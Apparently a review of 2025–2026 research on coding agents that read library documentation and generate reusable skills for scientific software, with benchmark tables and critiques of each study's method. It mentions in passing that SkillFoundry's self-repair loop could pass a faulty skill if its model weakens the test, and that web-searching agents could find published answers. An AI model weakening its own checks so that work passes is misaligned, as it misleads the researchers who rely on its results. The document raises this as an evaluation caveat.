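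A model can also fail to follow documentation in its prompt. Of the 270 API changes that Ashik and colleagues studied, changes to function parameters or names were the hardest. Even with full documentation, only 58% of the code that adopted such a change ran. In one case, GPT-4o-mini was given the documentation for unique_values, a fairly new NumPy function. It called the older function, unique, and used unique_values as a variable name, a mistake that does not stop the program. In another case, it picked the right SciPy function for numerical integration but set the rule to "genz-malek" instead of "genz-malik", which does stop the program.

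There is less evidence on current models, although Cipollone and colleagues and Li and colleagues both found that documentation still helped recent ones. Current agents still use libraries less than they could. In *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?*, Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 242 programming problems, each with a library that could supply much of the code needed. They told the agents to read the documentation and write as little of their own code as possible, but the agents often rewrote functions that the library already provided. Their programs passed about 85% of the tests with or without a library. A human-written library made the programs simpler, but they remained far more complicated than an expert's.

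The researchers also scored eight models on the correctness and simplicity of their programs, using the human-written libraries. A score of 100 means that a program passes every test and is as simple as the expert's solution. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 66.9. For GPT-5.6 Luna, firmer instructions mainly increased use of the library, while more reasoning mainly improved correctness. A skill can supply such instructions. In science, their value goes beyond shorter code, because an agent that writes its own version of an established routine loses the years of testing behind the original.

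Every problem in this experiment could be solved without a library, so the experiment measures how fully agents use the libraries they have, not what they gain from reading the documentation. It also tested only general programming libraries, so it provides little evidence about unfamiliar methods in physics or biology.

### Errors in loading libraries

Before Python code can use a library, an import statement has to load it. Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code*, examined these statements in 100 files written by models including Mistral and DeepSeek. The tasks came from real projects that used LangChain, AutoGen or CrewAI, which are frameworks for building AI applications. Two people compared each file with the official documentation and found errors in 84 of them, 228 in all:

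| Error | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong path to a real component | 93 | 40.8% |
| Missing import | 79 | 34.6% |
| Invented library, module or class | 28 | 12.3% |
| Outdated import | 17 | 7.5% |
| Unused import | 11 | 4.8% |

The most common error was importing a real component from the wrong module. One file imported ChatOpenAI from langchain.chat_models, although it is now in a separate package, langchain_openai. Most of these errors are easy to notice because the program stops immediately. An unused import is usually harmless, but an invented package name is more serious because an attacker can publish malicious code under it.

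Majdoub and colleagues then built a pipeline that consults the documentation. One agent lists the libraries a task requires. The pipeline finds their official pages and extracts import statements and short code examples, which a second agent uses to write the program. Another module checks that the code compiles and that the packages are available. A third agent compares the result with the documentation and sends any errors back for correction. Most programs needed about two rounds.

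They tested the pipeline on 300 new tasks with five AI frameworks:

| Model | Errors without the pipeline | Errors with it | Reduction | Programs rated correct, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 168 | 104 | 38.1% | 81%, 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 196 | 114 | 41.8% | 71%, 83% |
| Qwen3 | 212 | 122 | 42.5% | 67%, 82% |
| Mistral | 302 | 137 | 54.6% | 64%, 78% |
| Llama 3 | 339 | 176 | 48.1% | 61%, 77% |

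The pipeline does several things besides reading documentation, so the researchers removed its parts one at a time, using DeepSeek-V3. Removing the documentation search raised errors from 114 to 177, the largest increase from any single removal. That undid about three quarters of the pipeline's improvement over the model working alone. Removing the final agent, which checks the finished code against the documentation, raised errors to 149.

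The practical benefit is smaller than the reductions suggest. Of the 64 errors that GPT-5 avoided with the pipeline, 18 were unused imports. Its wrong import paths fell only from 35 to 31. "Correct" in the last column means only that the program compiled. The compilation check did not run the program's logic, so a function that computes the wrong standard deviation would pass.

It is also unclear how far the results apply to scientific software. The researchers chose these frameworks because their developers reorganise them often, which makes wrong import paths especially likely. An old astronomy package may keep the same import paths for a decade, but a model using it could still make mistakes with units or coordinate systems, which this study did not examine.

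### Reports from astronomy and quantum computing

Teams that work with specialised scientific libraries have built assistants for them, and their tests are closer to a researcher's real work. *Agent-based code generation for the Gammapy framework* (Kostunin, Sotnikov et al., 2025) describes an agent for Gammapy, a Python library that astronomers use to analyse gamma rays. The agent writes a complete script, runs it offline, and reads the error message if the script fails. It can also retrieve passages from Gammapy's tutorials. Its instructions contain rules from the developers, such as not to select observations by target name, so the agent in effect has a small curated skill built in.

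With o3 and GPT-5, the agent passed all of the smaller benchmark tasks, which concerned single astronomical sources. Several had numerical answers, such as the exact number of observations of a source, or the energy flux and the slope of the spectrum within a set tolerance. For the most complex task, a three-dimensional analysis, a script only had to run to the end in time to pass.

The agent tries again until its script passes the check or it runs out of attempts. In the benchmark, that check can include the right answer. An astronomer with a new observation has no right answer to check against, so by default the agent accepts the first script that finishes without an error. The perfect score therefore doesn't apply to ordinary use. The report also doesn't compare results with and without the tutorials. According to a note on the first page, a language model wrote the report's text from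 the agent's source code, which is another reason to be cautious about the details.

*QiboAgent* (Esposito, Papaluca and Carrazza, 2026) makes the comparison that the Gammapy report lacks. Qibo is a library for simulating and controlling quantum computers. The researchers wrote about 50 programming questions, such as how to create a particular quantum state or calculate its entanglement, and worked out the numerical results in advance. They then ran each model's code and compared its output with these results.

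Six models answered the questions on their own and with two kinds of search over Qibo's files. All did best with a search that combined exact keywords with similarity of meaning. Exact keywords help because two physical models in this field can have nearly the same name. Qwen3-Coder, a 30-billion-parameter model that can run on a single powerful computer, reached 90.2% with this search. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 56.9% through Google's own web interface and 80% with the researchers' search. Made-up functions and modules also became less common.

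This is the strongest result here for a specialised scientific library, because the test compared numerical results as well as checking whether the code ran. But the search covered Qibo's source code and example notebooks as well as its documentation, so the gain cannot be attributed to the documentation alone. The questions also came from the team that built the assistant.

### From one answer to a reusable skill

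In nearly all these experiments, a model writes a piece of code for one task and then starts afresh on the next. A wrong setting therefore counts as one failure among hundreds, and the success rate does not measure how many later results would be affected if an agent saved that setting in a skill.

The experiments also leave out work that a skill's author has to do. The experimenters chose the task, and often the relevant function too. The model did not have to work out which tasks future users would bring, or write instructions that another agent could follow without seeing the original documentation. The experiments do not test whether a stored skill becomes outdated when the library changes, because the model reads the documentation afresh for each task.

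On the other hand, starting afresh may understate what an agent could achieve by keeping what it learns. *Learning from Execution* (2026) argues that, besides having a list of functions, a model must understand the limits on their use, how they work together, and how to approach a whole task. Its system, MemCoder, turns the results of running code into written guidelines, stores them for later tasks, and updates them as it gains experience.

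## Two scientific systems that build skills from outside sources

Researchers have built two systems that save what an agent learns from outside sources so that it does not have to start over on each task. CASCADE, published in December 2025 by a team in Berkeley and Lausanne, uses web searches to help solve a scientist's problem and can store the solution in memory. SkillFoundry, published in April 2026 by a team at Carnegie Mellon University, searches for material on a scientific topic and turns it into skill folders, usually before anyone has a task for them. Both use documentation alongside other sources, such as example notebooks and source code, so their results do not isolate the value of documentation.

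### How CASCADE solves a problem

*CASCADE* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which several agents divide the work. A scientist types a request in ordinary language. An agent called the Orchestrator searches the memory for related solutions and asks a question if the request is unclear. In one conversation, the researchers asked for a description of silicon dioxide but gave the database number of tin dioxide, and the Orchestrator asked about the mismatch before doing anything else.

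For a simple request, the Orchestrator writes the code and runs it. If that fails, or if the request looks difficult, it passes the problem to DeepSolver, a group of agents that works in four steps:

1. The Solution Researcher searches the web, extracts code examples from the pages it finds and writes a first program. Its extraction tool recognises Sphinx sites and notebooks, and keeps the text around each example as well as the code.
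2. The Code Agent installs any missing packages, runs the program once and decides whether the result needs debugging.
3. If it does, three Debug Agents work on the program at the same time. They can fix an obvious mistake, look up function names in the installed library, read its source code or search the web again.
4. The Output Processor compares the results and picks one. It prefers an answer that several Debug Agents reached.

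The installed library is a useful source because it is always the version the code will run on. An agent that checks it can discover that a web page is out of date.

However, the Debug Agents start work only if the Code Agent detects a problem. A crash is easy to detect, but a program that prints 1.63 for the labstats readings looks like a success, so its answer would go straight to the last step. Agreement among the Debug Agents is also weaker evidence than it seems, because all three use the same model and start from the same draft, so they can all make the same mistake.

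### The SciSkillBench results

To test DeepSolver, Huang and colleagues wrote SciSkillBench, a set of 116 tasks in materials science and chemistry. Of these, 76 involve data, such as looking up a material in a database, and 40 involve computation, such as simulating a molecule. Half of the tasks name functions or steps to use, and the other half give only the goal. The published examples show the same problem in both wordings, so the set probably contains 58 distinct problems.

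Some tasks need software or data that are too new for most models to have seen in training. In one, the agent must load OBELiX, a dataset of battery electrolytes, and find the symmetry group of its first crystal before and after a transformation. In other tasks, the documentation could mislead an agent. At the time, the guides to the Materials Project, a large materials database, and to pymatgen-db, a related library, contained code examples that no longer matched the software.

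Each task has a known answer, and a program checked whether the agent's result was close enough to it. This reference-value test can catch silent errors that affect the final answer, but Huang and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could still pass with a faulty step along the way. They also left out a few runs where the system itself broke down, for example by producing malformed output, so the success rates may be slightly too high.

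They ran every task three times with each of nine models. In the simplest condition, the model wrote a program without any help and ran it once. In the second, it could search the web and keep correcting its code. The third was the full DeepSolver. These are the success rates for five of the models, in percent:

| Model | One attempt | Search and debugging | Full DeepSolver |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.4 | 89.7 | 93.3 |
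| o3 | 23.1 | 80.8 | 91.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 16.0 | 45.7 | 72.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder, 30B | 21.4 | 34.1 | 64.4 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 6.4 | 5.7 | 19.9 |

With GPT-5, ordinary search and debugging accounted for 54 of the 58 points between the first column and the last. The rest of the design added only 3.5 points. It helped weaker models more, adding 30 points for Qwen3-Coder, perhaps because they are worse at choosing how to investigate an error without help.

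Huang and colleagues also tested Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reached 82.5%, below GPT-5 with search and debugging. The two set-ups used different models, so the gap cannot show which harness is better. With GPT-4.1-mini, a much cheaper model, DeepSolver solved 89.7% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts, against 87.9% for Claude Code. If every attempt counts, Claude Code was ahead by almost ten points. The second comparison is closer to ordinary use, because a researcher who doesn't know the answer cannot tell which of three attempts to keep.

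With GPT-5, DeepSolver still reached 85.4% without its web search and extraction tools, but fell to 62.6% without debugging and the tools for inspecting libraries. GPT-4.1 did better without the web tools, which it rarely used when it had them. A capable model can apparently learn a lot by running code, reading the errors and inspecting the installed library. Many of the tasks use well-known packages, such as RDKit for chemistry, that were probably in the models' training data, so this may be less true of obscure software.

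The scores are also a year old. In *CompMat-Bench* (2026), a newer benchmark of 94 tasks from published materials studies, agents based on nine models passed 62.8% to 97.9% of them when the instructions fully described the method. The tasks differ, so the percentages are not directly comparable, but high scores on single research steps no longer seem to require a system like CASCADE. The stronger agents did worse only on long workflows with less guidance.

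### Undocumented software and saved corrections

In one demonstration, CASCADE had to use Alab-GPSS, an in-house program that the Berkeley team uses to design experiments for its automated laboratory. The program is not public, so no model could have been trained on it, and it has no documentation, so the agent had to learn it from the source code. The agent noticed that the function for balancing the amounts of the ingredients did not work properly, and did the calculation itself. After several attempts, it submitted a job to make a lithium compound, and the researchers checked the code before they switched on the equipment.

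The agent's workaround was reasonable for one experiment, but if it were saved in a skill, agents using that skill would keep bypassing the function even after the laboratory repaired it.

CASCADE saves a solution when the user indicates satisfaction, which is a weak condition because a scientist can be satisfied with a plausible but wrong number. GPT-4o-mini extracts the main points, and the system also stores the full original text. These memory entries serve as skills, although they are not folders with a SKILL.md.

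Huang and colleagues switched the memory off for every system in the benchmark, so the 93.3% measures how well DeepSolver handles a new problem, not whether saved solutions help with later ones. They show the memory in use only in a demonstration about lithium cobalt oxide, a battery material.

The researchers asked CASCADE for the average voltage of the battery as lithium leaves the material. CASCADE planned to take the structure of the lithium-free material from a database, but they told it to remove the lithium atoms from the original crystal. Later they explained how to choose a realistic structure with half the lithium removed. CASCADE stored this advice and retrieved it in a new conversation. There, it repeated the calculation with four versions of a simulation model and extended it to another range of lithium content.

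Because the system remembered the advice, the researchers presumably did not have to explain everything again. But the advice came from experts who could see what was wrong, so the case is more about storing human corrections than learning from documentation. The demonstration also did not include a run without memory for comparison.

A fair comparison would have to separate memory from skills, because both carry procedures from one task to the next. An agent that remembers how it solved a task last week may succeed again without any help from the skill it has just loaded. To separate the two, Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SkillBuffBench*, plan to run each task without a skill, with a hand-picked skill, and with a library from which the agent must choose, each with memory off and with memory on. They have four tasks so far, including identifying a crystal from its X-ray diffraction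 pattern. They know of no earlier agent benchmark that varied memory in this way. They published the design in November 2026, before the runs were complete, so the paper does not include results on how much memory helps.

### How SkillFoundry builds a library

SkillFoundry organises its work around a topic tree. According to *SKILLFOUNDRY*, people drew up the first version, with computational biology and neighbouring fields as the main branches and individual tasks at the tips. The system records each branch's sources and tested skills, then works on branches with plenty of material but few working skills.

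For the chosen branch, a model looks for official documentation, maintained code repositories, notebooks and papers. From these it extracts an "operational contract", which lists the skill's task, inputs, outputs, required software, steps and sources. The model then turns the contract into a folder with instructions and, where possible, scripts, examples and tests.

SkillFoundry uses three kinds of test:

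- An execution test runs the skill's test command or a short example.
- A system test covers skills that depend on special infrastructure, such as the program that schedules jobs on a computing cluster.
- A synthetic-data test feeds the skill made-up inputs. It checks that the skill accepts every argument in its contract and gives the same output each time.

The synthetic-data test catches mistakes that a single run can miss, such as an option that the contract mentions but the script ignores. It would not catch the labstats mistake, because that script returns 1.63 every time.

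When a skill fails, a model looks for the cause, revises the skill or the test, and reruns the test. A faulty skill can therefore pass here too if the model weakens the test.

The system then compares an agent's work with and without the skill on a few cases, and revises the skill if it gives no clear advantage. Finally, it looks for similar skills in its own library and on public skill sites. It merges skills that complement each other and removes those that are redundant or keep failing. Human approval is not a regular stage, although the system can mark a skill for review.

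When the team wrote its paper, the library contained 286 skills from 394 sources. The skills covered 254 subject areas, so most areas had only one skill. The team classed 71.1% of its mined skills as new because a keyword search of public libraries found nothing that did the same task.

All 286 skills passed the required tests because the system is designed to repair or drop any skill that fails. The team acknowledges that most skills have had little testing beyond this internal process and advises caution where reliability matters. Even so, it has gone further than Kassis and colleagues, who report no tests of whether their 163 scientific skills help agents with tasks.

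### Results with and without the skills

The team tested the library on MoSciBench, a benchmark with six scientific datasets on subjects including cyclones, population genetics and stress among nurses. Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex-mini answered the questions with and without the skills. The benchmark's published code and its paper use different scoring rules, so the team reported results under both. With the skills, the average score rose from 61.2% to 66.7% under the code's rule and from 43.9% to 53.1% under the paper's.

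These averages are based on few answers. The percentages are consistent with datasets of 13 to 17 questions each, 88 in total. If so, the agent answered five more questions correctly with the skills under one rule and eight more under the other. An agent's score can change by a few questions between runs, so the gain is encouraging but uncertain.

All the code in this test ran successfully, with and without skills, so an execution test would have caught none of the wrong answers. Even with the skills, the agent lost a third of the marks under one scoring rule and almost half under the other.

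The skills also came from a stronger model than the one that used them. GPT-5.4 did the searching and writing, so some of the gain may come from its training rather than the sources. The team could have checked this by having GPT-5.4 write a second set of skills without sources.

In another test, the team asked SkillFoundry to build a skill for one particular job. The data came from 228,635 cells in developing human hearts, and the job was to label each cell by type, such as muscle cell or blood cell. Without the skill, Codex sorted the cells into groups and named each group from a few marker genes. The skill gave it a longer procedure that refined the labels and checked each cell against its neighbours. The team also ran SpatialAgent, an agent with tools that experts had chosen for this kind of data:

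| Agent | Cells with a label (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 81.1 | 68.5 |
| Codex with the generated skill | 99.2 | 82.9 |
| SpatialAgent | 100.0 | 87.1 |

The skill closed most of the gap to the expert-built agent, which also had the advantage of a reference dataset with known labels. The paper's definition of accuracy suggests that cells without a label count as wrong. If so, about 84% of the labels that Codex assigned were correct, both with and without the skill, and the skill mainly led the agent to label cells that it would otherwise have left undecided, at about the same accuracy. This is still useful to a biologist who needs the whole tissue labelled, but less so to one who would prefer doubtful cells to stay unlabelled.

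### A missing filter in scDRS

The most instructive test involved scDRS, a program that looks for the cells involved in a disease or trait. It starts with a set of genes that large genetic studies have linked to the trait. It then scores each cell by how active those genes are and compares the score against many control sets of genes, according to its *FAQ*. Later steps combine the scores by cell type.

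The SkillFoundry team used human genetic data on height and a public collection of mouse cells. It ran Biomni, a general biomedical agent with no built-in knowledge of scDRS, on the task three times without a generated skill and three times with one. Experts in statistical genetics, who didn't know which runs had used the skill, compared the results with their own reference analysis.

Each run received an error measurement and a completeness score. The error is the root-mean-square difference (the square root of the average squared difference) between the agent's cell scores and the experts'. The completeness score gives a run one point for each of seven requirements it meets, such as correcting for the large number of statistical tests and identifying cartilage cells as the type most strongly linked to height.

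| Run | Skill | Error | Completeness (of 7) | Note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 0.16 | 3 | Filter not switched on |
| 2 | No | 0.16 | 4 | Small departure from the experts' method |
| 3 | No | 0.00 | 4 | Exact scores, incomplete analysis |
| 4 | Yes | 0.06 | 6 | Nearly complete |
| 5 | Yes | 0.00 | 7 | Complete, exact scores |
| 6 | Yes | 0.00 | 3 | Exact scores, incomplete report |

The mean error fell from 0.11 to 0.02. According to *SKILLFOUNDRY*, Biomni without the skill often left out the parameter that filters the data, so scDRS included noisy genes in its scores. The notes on the individual runs record this omission only for run 1. Run 2 had the same error to two decimal places, so it may have had the same cause.

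The filter removes cells with fewer than 250 active genes, and genes active in fewer than 50 cells. Without it, scDRS still gives every cell a score, so the omission causes a silent error.

scDRS's own documentation makes the omission easy. Researchers can use the program in two ways, by typing commands or by calling its functions from Python, and the filter has a different default in each:

| Place in the documentation | Filter |
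|---|---|
| Command that computes the scores, default | On |
| Python function that loads the data, default | Off |
| Python example on the front page | Off |

scDRS's *CLI* page, the guide to the commands, gives the first default, and the scDRS page for the Python function gives the second. The example on the scDRS front page switches the filter off explicitly. It also switches off normalisation, which adjusts for differences in the total amount of genetic material read from each cell and is on by default in both interfaces. Both settings are presumably right for the tiny sample file in the example, but not necessarily for a researcher's own data.

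The SkillFoundry team does not say which interface Biomni used, so the documentation may not have caused the omission. But an agent that used the Python function with its defaults, or copied the front-page example, would leave the filter off. In experiments with documentation, Chen and colleagues found that models tend to copy settings from examples.

A skill can prevent the mistake with one line that turns the filter on, but a skill copied from the front-page example would repeat it. Both versions could have passed the execution and synthetic-data tests, because both accept the inputs and return stable scores. Experts noticed the difference because they had done the analysis themselves and could compare the numbers.

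The evidence that the skill caused the improvement is weak, because there were only three runs with it and three without. Two runs with the skill matched the experts' scores exactly, but so did one without it. The skill also didn't guarantee a full analysis, since run 6, which used it, tied for the lowest completeness score.

The team was also unusually well placed to test scDRS, because one of the SkillFoundry researchers, Martin Jinye Zhang, is the first author of the paper that introduced it. That probably made the reference analysis more trustworthy, but most researchers who generate a skill for an unfamiliar library have no such colleague. The team also chose the task used to test its own system.

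Another possible complication is that a system that searches the web for its material could find published answers. The scDRS front page links to results for 74 diseases and traits on the same collection of mouse cells. Dong and colleagues guard against this in their own benchmark by blocking access to the publication behind each task and to the repositories that hold its data. A test on unpublished data would serve the same purpose.

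### A rerun by another team

Li and colleagues ran SkillFoundry as a comparison for ScienceCUA, their system for operating scientific programs through windows and menus. They had SkillFoundry build skills for the same six programs and tested those skills on the same 168 tasks.

SkillFoundry's skills helped much less than they had in the original tests. Across six combinations of model and harness, they changed the average success rate by between −0.4 and +3.0 percentage points. ScienceCUA's own documentation-based library raised it by 5.7 to 9.1 points in the same settings. For all four models run without a vendor's harness, searching the official manual for each task and giving the model the best passages also worked better than SkillFoundry's skills.

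Some of the skills lowered success rates. Grok-4.6 solved 19 of the 31 tasks in KAlgebra, the graphing calculator, without help, but only 14 with SkillFoundry's skills. Qwen-3.8 Max's success rate on the mapping program GRASS GIS fell from 29% to 21%.

Li and colleagues had an interest in the outcome, and their set-up did not suit SkillFoundry especially well. ScienceCUA received the manuals, but SkillFoundry does not accept documents directly, so it had to search for sources using each program's name and version. Unlike in the cell-labelling and scDRS tests, it had no description of the kind of tasks to come. Many of the tasks also required clicking through menus, while SkillFoundry's published successes involved writing and running code. Li and colleagues ran only one cycle of searching, building and testing for each program, but SkillFoundry relies on repeated cycles to fill gaps and improve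 weak skills.

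## Controlled comparisons of generated and human-written skills

SkillFoundry and ScienceCUA both raised success rates in their own teams' tests, but neither team compared its skills with human-written ones for the same tasks. Several benchmarks published in 2026 make that comparison, and their results seem to conflict. Generated skills gave no benefit on average in a February benchmark, but a very different set of generated skills beat the human-written ones in an October benchmark.

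### SkillsBench: skills written from memory

In *SkillsBench*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 84 tasks from 11 fields, including finance, software engineering and natural science. Each task came with one or more curated skills, and a run passed only if it met every one of a fixed set of programmed checks. The researchers used seven pairs of model and harness: four Claude models in Claude Code, two Gemini models in Gemini CLI and GPT-5.2 in Codex. With curated skills, the average pass rate rose from 24.3% to 40.6%, a gain of 16.2 percentage points before rounding.

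In a third condition, the agents wrote their own skills. A prompt told the agent to work out what knowledge the task required, write one to five skill files, and then solve the task with their help. Gemini CLI did not support this condition, so only five pairs took part. These are their pass rates in percent:

| Model | No skills | Self-generated skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 22.0 | 21.6 | 45.3 |
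| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.6 | 32.0 | 44.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.3 | 15.2 | 31.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 27.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 30.6 | 25.0 | 44.7 |
| Average | 22.3 | 21.0 | 38.8 |

Self-generated skills therefore lowered the average by 1.3 points. The right baseline is 22.3%, the average for these five pairs, because the 24.3% average for all seven includes the two Gemini models.

In this condition, the models had to write skills from their own knowledge before trying the task. It does not test skills written from documentation, which Li, Chen and colleagues list as future work to automate. Their analysis of the failures suggests where documentation might help. Some agents identified the kind of knowledge they needed but wrote vague advice, such as to use pandas for data processing, without the function names that a manual would supply. Other agents did not identify that a task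 needed specialist knowledge.

The curated skills had advantages that most skills lack. According to *SkillsBench Review*, a critique of the benchmark, the people who contributed the tasks also wrote the skills. One skill's script compared hedge-fund holdings for exactly the two quarters in its task, although the benchmark's rules forbid values taken from a task. The admission rules also favoured tasks where skills help. Contributors had to confirm that their task was much easier with the skills, and reviewers tried each task with and without them before accepting it. Some of the 16.2-point gain therefore comes from the choice of tasks, and skills in ordinary use will usually add less.

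Even so, the curated skills lowered the pass rate on 16 of the 84 tasks. In natural science, they raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 44.9%. The largest gain, from 34.2% to 86.1% in healthcare, was measured on two tasks.

Any skill also gives the model more text to read, which alone could change its behaviour. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) controlled for this by also testing irrelevant text of the same length in the format of a skill. The study gave nine model configurations one generated skill for each of four stages of data-science work, such as cleaning data or choosing a statistical test. Across 56 tasks, the skills brought no reliable improvement over the task prompt alone and did about as well as the irrelevant text, so their content seems to have contributed very little.

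### Skill∞: skills revised against tests

Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill∞*, had a model test and revise its skills before anyone used them. They ran GPT-6 Luna in Codex CLI on 83 SkillsBench tasks, five times each. The figures are pass rates in percent:

| Skills | All 83 tasks | 14 science tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5 | 50.0 |
| Self-generated, as in the original benchmark | 42.9 | 42.9 |
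| SkillCreator | 48.0 | 48.6 |
| SkillEvolver | 54.5 | 52.9 |
| Human-written | 56.4 | 67.1 |
| Skill∞, basic procedure | 55.9 | 60.0 |
| Skill∞, improved procedure | 60.7 | 57.1 |

The second row reports a repeat of the February experiment with a much newer model, and skills written from memory still did not help. SkillCreator is Anthropic's published guide to writing skills, which the agent followed without human input. SkillEvolver is an earlier system that revises a skill over two rounds.

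Skill∞ begins with a nearly empty skill that names the task and gives only general advice, such as to inspect the files. An agent called the meta agent, which uses the same model as the agent doing the tasks, then improves the skill in a loop:

1. It reads the record of earlier versions and their scores.
2. It requests trial runs of the current version on training tasks and looks for the causes of failures.
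3. It writes one or two new versions. For each, it predicts what the change will fix and states a result that would prove the prediction wrong.
4. It has the new versions scored on a validation set.
5. A separate reviewer, who cannot see the meta agent's reasoning, rejects versions that change nothing of substance, that agents never load or that are unusable as written.
6. It chooses which version to build on, or stops.

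The loop can produce up to four new versions of each skill. It reads about 8.7 million tokens per skill on average, though most are repeats that cost less to process.

The instructions for the loop are also a skill, and Tao and colleagues first used the loop to improve them. They judged each version of the instructions by how much the skills written with it improved on their starting versions. This accounts for the 4.8-point gain between the last two rows of the table, although the science score fell by 2.9 points.

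The meta agent could read the training tasks' tests and reference solutions as well as the records of the trial runs. In one task, the agent had to export the parts of a three-dimensional scene both as separate files and as combined groups. With the starting skill, it failed every test run. The meta agent saw that the individual parts were correct but a combined file was not. It then read the code that had generated the right answer and found two rules the agent had missed, one about which group a part belongs to and one about coordinates. It added both rules and a working script to the skill, and the agent then passed all five test runs.

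A model wrote these skills, but human expertise shaped them through the tests and solutions, which someone has to write first, as with ScienceCUA's practice tasks. Tao and colleagues also limit the method to fields where a program can score results reliably.

Skill∞'s lead over human-written skills also varies by field. Overall, Skill∞ passed 252 of 415 runs, compared with 234 for the human-written skills. It led by 13 passes each in mathematics and software engineering but trailed by a total of 18 across science, cybersecurity and finance. In science, it passed 40 of 70 runs, compared with 47 for the human-written skills.

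Tao and colleagues repeated the comparison with another model and then with another harness. The human-written skills again scored higher in science, by 71.4% to 68.6% and by 58.6% to 57.1%. Those gaps correspond to two runs and one run, so they are equally consistent with no difference. The optimised skills did not score higher in science in any of the three comparisons.

The two kinds of skill also helped with different tasks. The agent failed nineteen tasks both on its own and with human-written skills, but passed 30.5% of its runs on them with Skill∞'s skills. It solved some other tasks only with human-written skills, passing at least 40% of its runs on each. With Skill∞'s skills, it passed just 29.2% of its runs on those tasks. A laboratory that already has a good human-written skill would therefore take a risk by replacing it with an optimised one.

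### Skill-α: learning to edit from documents

Skill∞ learns from trial runs and solutions. *Progressive Agent Skill Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (Shen, Piao and colleagues, 2026) describes Skill-α, which starts from documents. This makes it the closest of these systems to an agent that writes a skill from a manual.

Skill-α is a small model with 8 billion parameters, trained to build up a skill as it reads. It reads short documents whole and long ones one segment at a time. At each step, it receives the current skill and the new segment, then makes one edit. It can create rules, update existing ones, merge rules that overlap, remove misleading or redundant ones, or leave the skill unchanged.

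Training such a model requires a way to score each edit. A well-written edit may be useless, and an agent that answers correctly after an edit might have done so without it. Shen and colleagues therefore use what they call a rollback reward. A fixed agent answers the same question with the old skill and with the edited one, and the edit earns a reward only if the score rises. Leaving the skill unchanged earns the reward if none of the other edits sampled at that step improves the score.

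In symbols, let r_old be the score with the old skill and r_new(A) the score after edit A. The reward R(A) is then:

```
R(A) = 1   if A changes the skill and r_new(A) > r_old
R(A) = 1   if A leaves the skill unchanged and
           r_new(B) ≤ r_old for every other valid edit B in the sample
R(A) = 0   otherwise
```

The model samples eight edits at each step, and training makes those that score above the sample's average more likely in future.

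Suppose an agent's skill for labstats uses spread(values), and a candidate edit adds advice from the next segment of the manual to use ddof=1 for a sample. The agent is tested on estimating the spread from the readings 2, 4 and 6. It answers 1.63 with the old skill and 2 with the new one, so the edit earns 1 if the scoring guide expects 2. If the guide accepts any positive number, both answers score the same and the edit earns 0, even though it improves the skill.

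The researchers tested the skills on CL-Bench, a set of tasks that depend on a supplied document, with GPT-5.5 grading the answers against a scoring guide for each task. On average across four categories, GPT-4o passed 10.4% of the tasks with Skill-α's skills, 7.3% with those of the best rival method, and 8.6% without any skill. Skill-α's gain was therefore 3.1 points over the best rival but only 1.8 points over no skill. All four rival methods did worse than no skill, so turning a document into a skill can evidently lower the pass rate.

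The most informative comparison changed the training while keeping the documents the same. The pass rate was 3.5% without reinforcement learning and 3.7% with reinforcement learning that rewarded the score after each edit instead of the improvement over the old skill. Even with good source material, the model needed to learn which edits made a difference.

These pass rates are very low, and some of the gains come from only a few tasks. The largest gain, from 4.3% to 9.7% on tasks that follow a procedure, is consistent with an increase from four passes to nine out of 93 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's pass rate rose slightly with the same skills, from 7.7% to 9.6%, so the benefit was not specific to GPT-4o. Shen and colleagues also trained the system to write skills from records of past runs. On tau2-bench, which simulates customer service, these skills raised GPT-4o's average from 33.3% to 55.8%,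 compared with 49.2% for the best rival.

Skill-α needs scored questions only during training. Once trained, it can turn a new document into a skill without them, which would suit a library that has a manual but no tests. However, the resulting skill would be untested, and CL-Bench does not show how well the method works on software documentation in particular.

*RESOURCE2SKILL* (2026) reports more encouraging results for skills extracted from material that people made for other people, in several media. The average score rose from 45.0% to 56.8%, with a gain in all 28 combinations of model and subject area. A model did the scoring, but blinded human raters also preferred the work done with skills, in 85.5% of the ratings that were not ties. The result shows that good sources can help, but the main comparison did not include human-written skills, so it does not show how close the extracted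 skills come to an expert's.

### A finance study that separates instructions from code

A human-written skill often contains working code as well as advice, and generated skills may lose because they lack the code. Bek, Bok and Sun (2026), in *Knowledge or Calculator?*, tested the two parts separately on 12 kinds of investment task, such as building a portfolio or estimating losses in a crisis. Programs scored each answer from 0 to 1. The main analysis covers eight models:

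| What the agent had | Mean score |
|---|---|
| No skill | 0.366 |
| Skills it wrote itself | 0.371 |
| Human-written instructions only | 0.422 |
| Human-written instructions and code | 0.528 |
| Human-written code only | 0.561 |

Human-written skills added 16.2 points, which happens to match the SkillsBench figure. Self-generated skills added 0.5 points, which is within the margin of error, and doubled the typical token count. The agents had to write these skills, load them and finish the task within 12 turns, which left little time for testing. In a smaller follow-up with four models, the researchers stopped truncating long documents. Self-generated skills then added 3.9 points, and comparable human-written instructions scored another 6.6 points higher.

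Most of the advantage of human-written skills came from their code. Models tended to choose the right calculation but corrupt long tables of numbers when copying them between steps, and the human-written scripts avoided that copying. Adding instructions could even lower scores, as in the crisis task, where agents scored 0.469 with code alone and 0.281 with code and instructions, partly because reading used up their turns. The two conditions also differed in how agents accessed the code, which may explain some of the gap.

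Part of the measured gain came from the way the benchmark scored answers. In one task, the agent had to identify a portfolio's risks, and the scoring program accepted only four exact labels, which the human-written skill listed. In an analysis of six models, after Bek and colleagues corrected this and two similar problems, the gain from skills on that task fell from 37.6 points to 7.9. The overall gain for those models fell less, from 21.8 points to 19.2.

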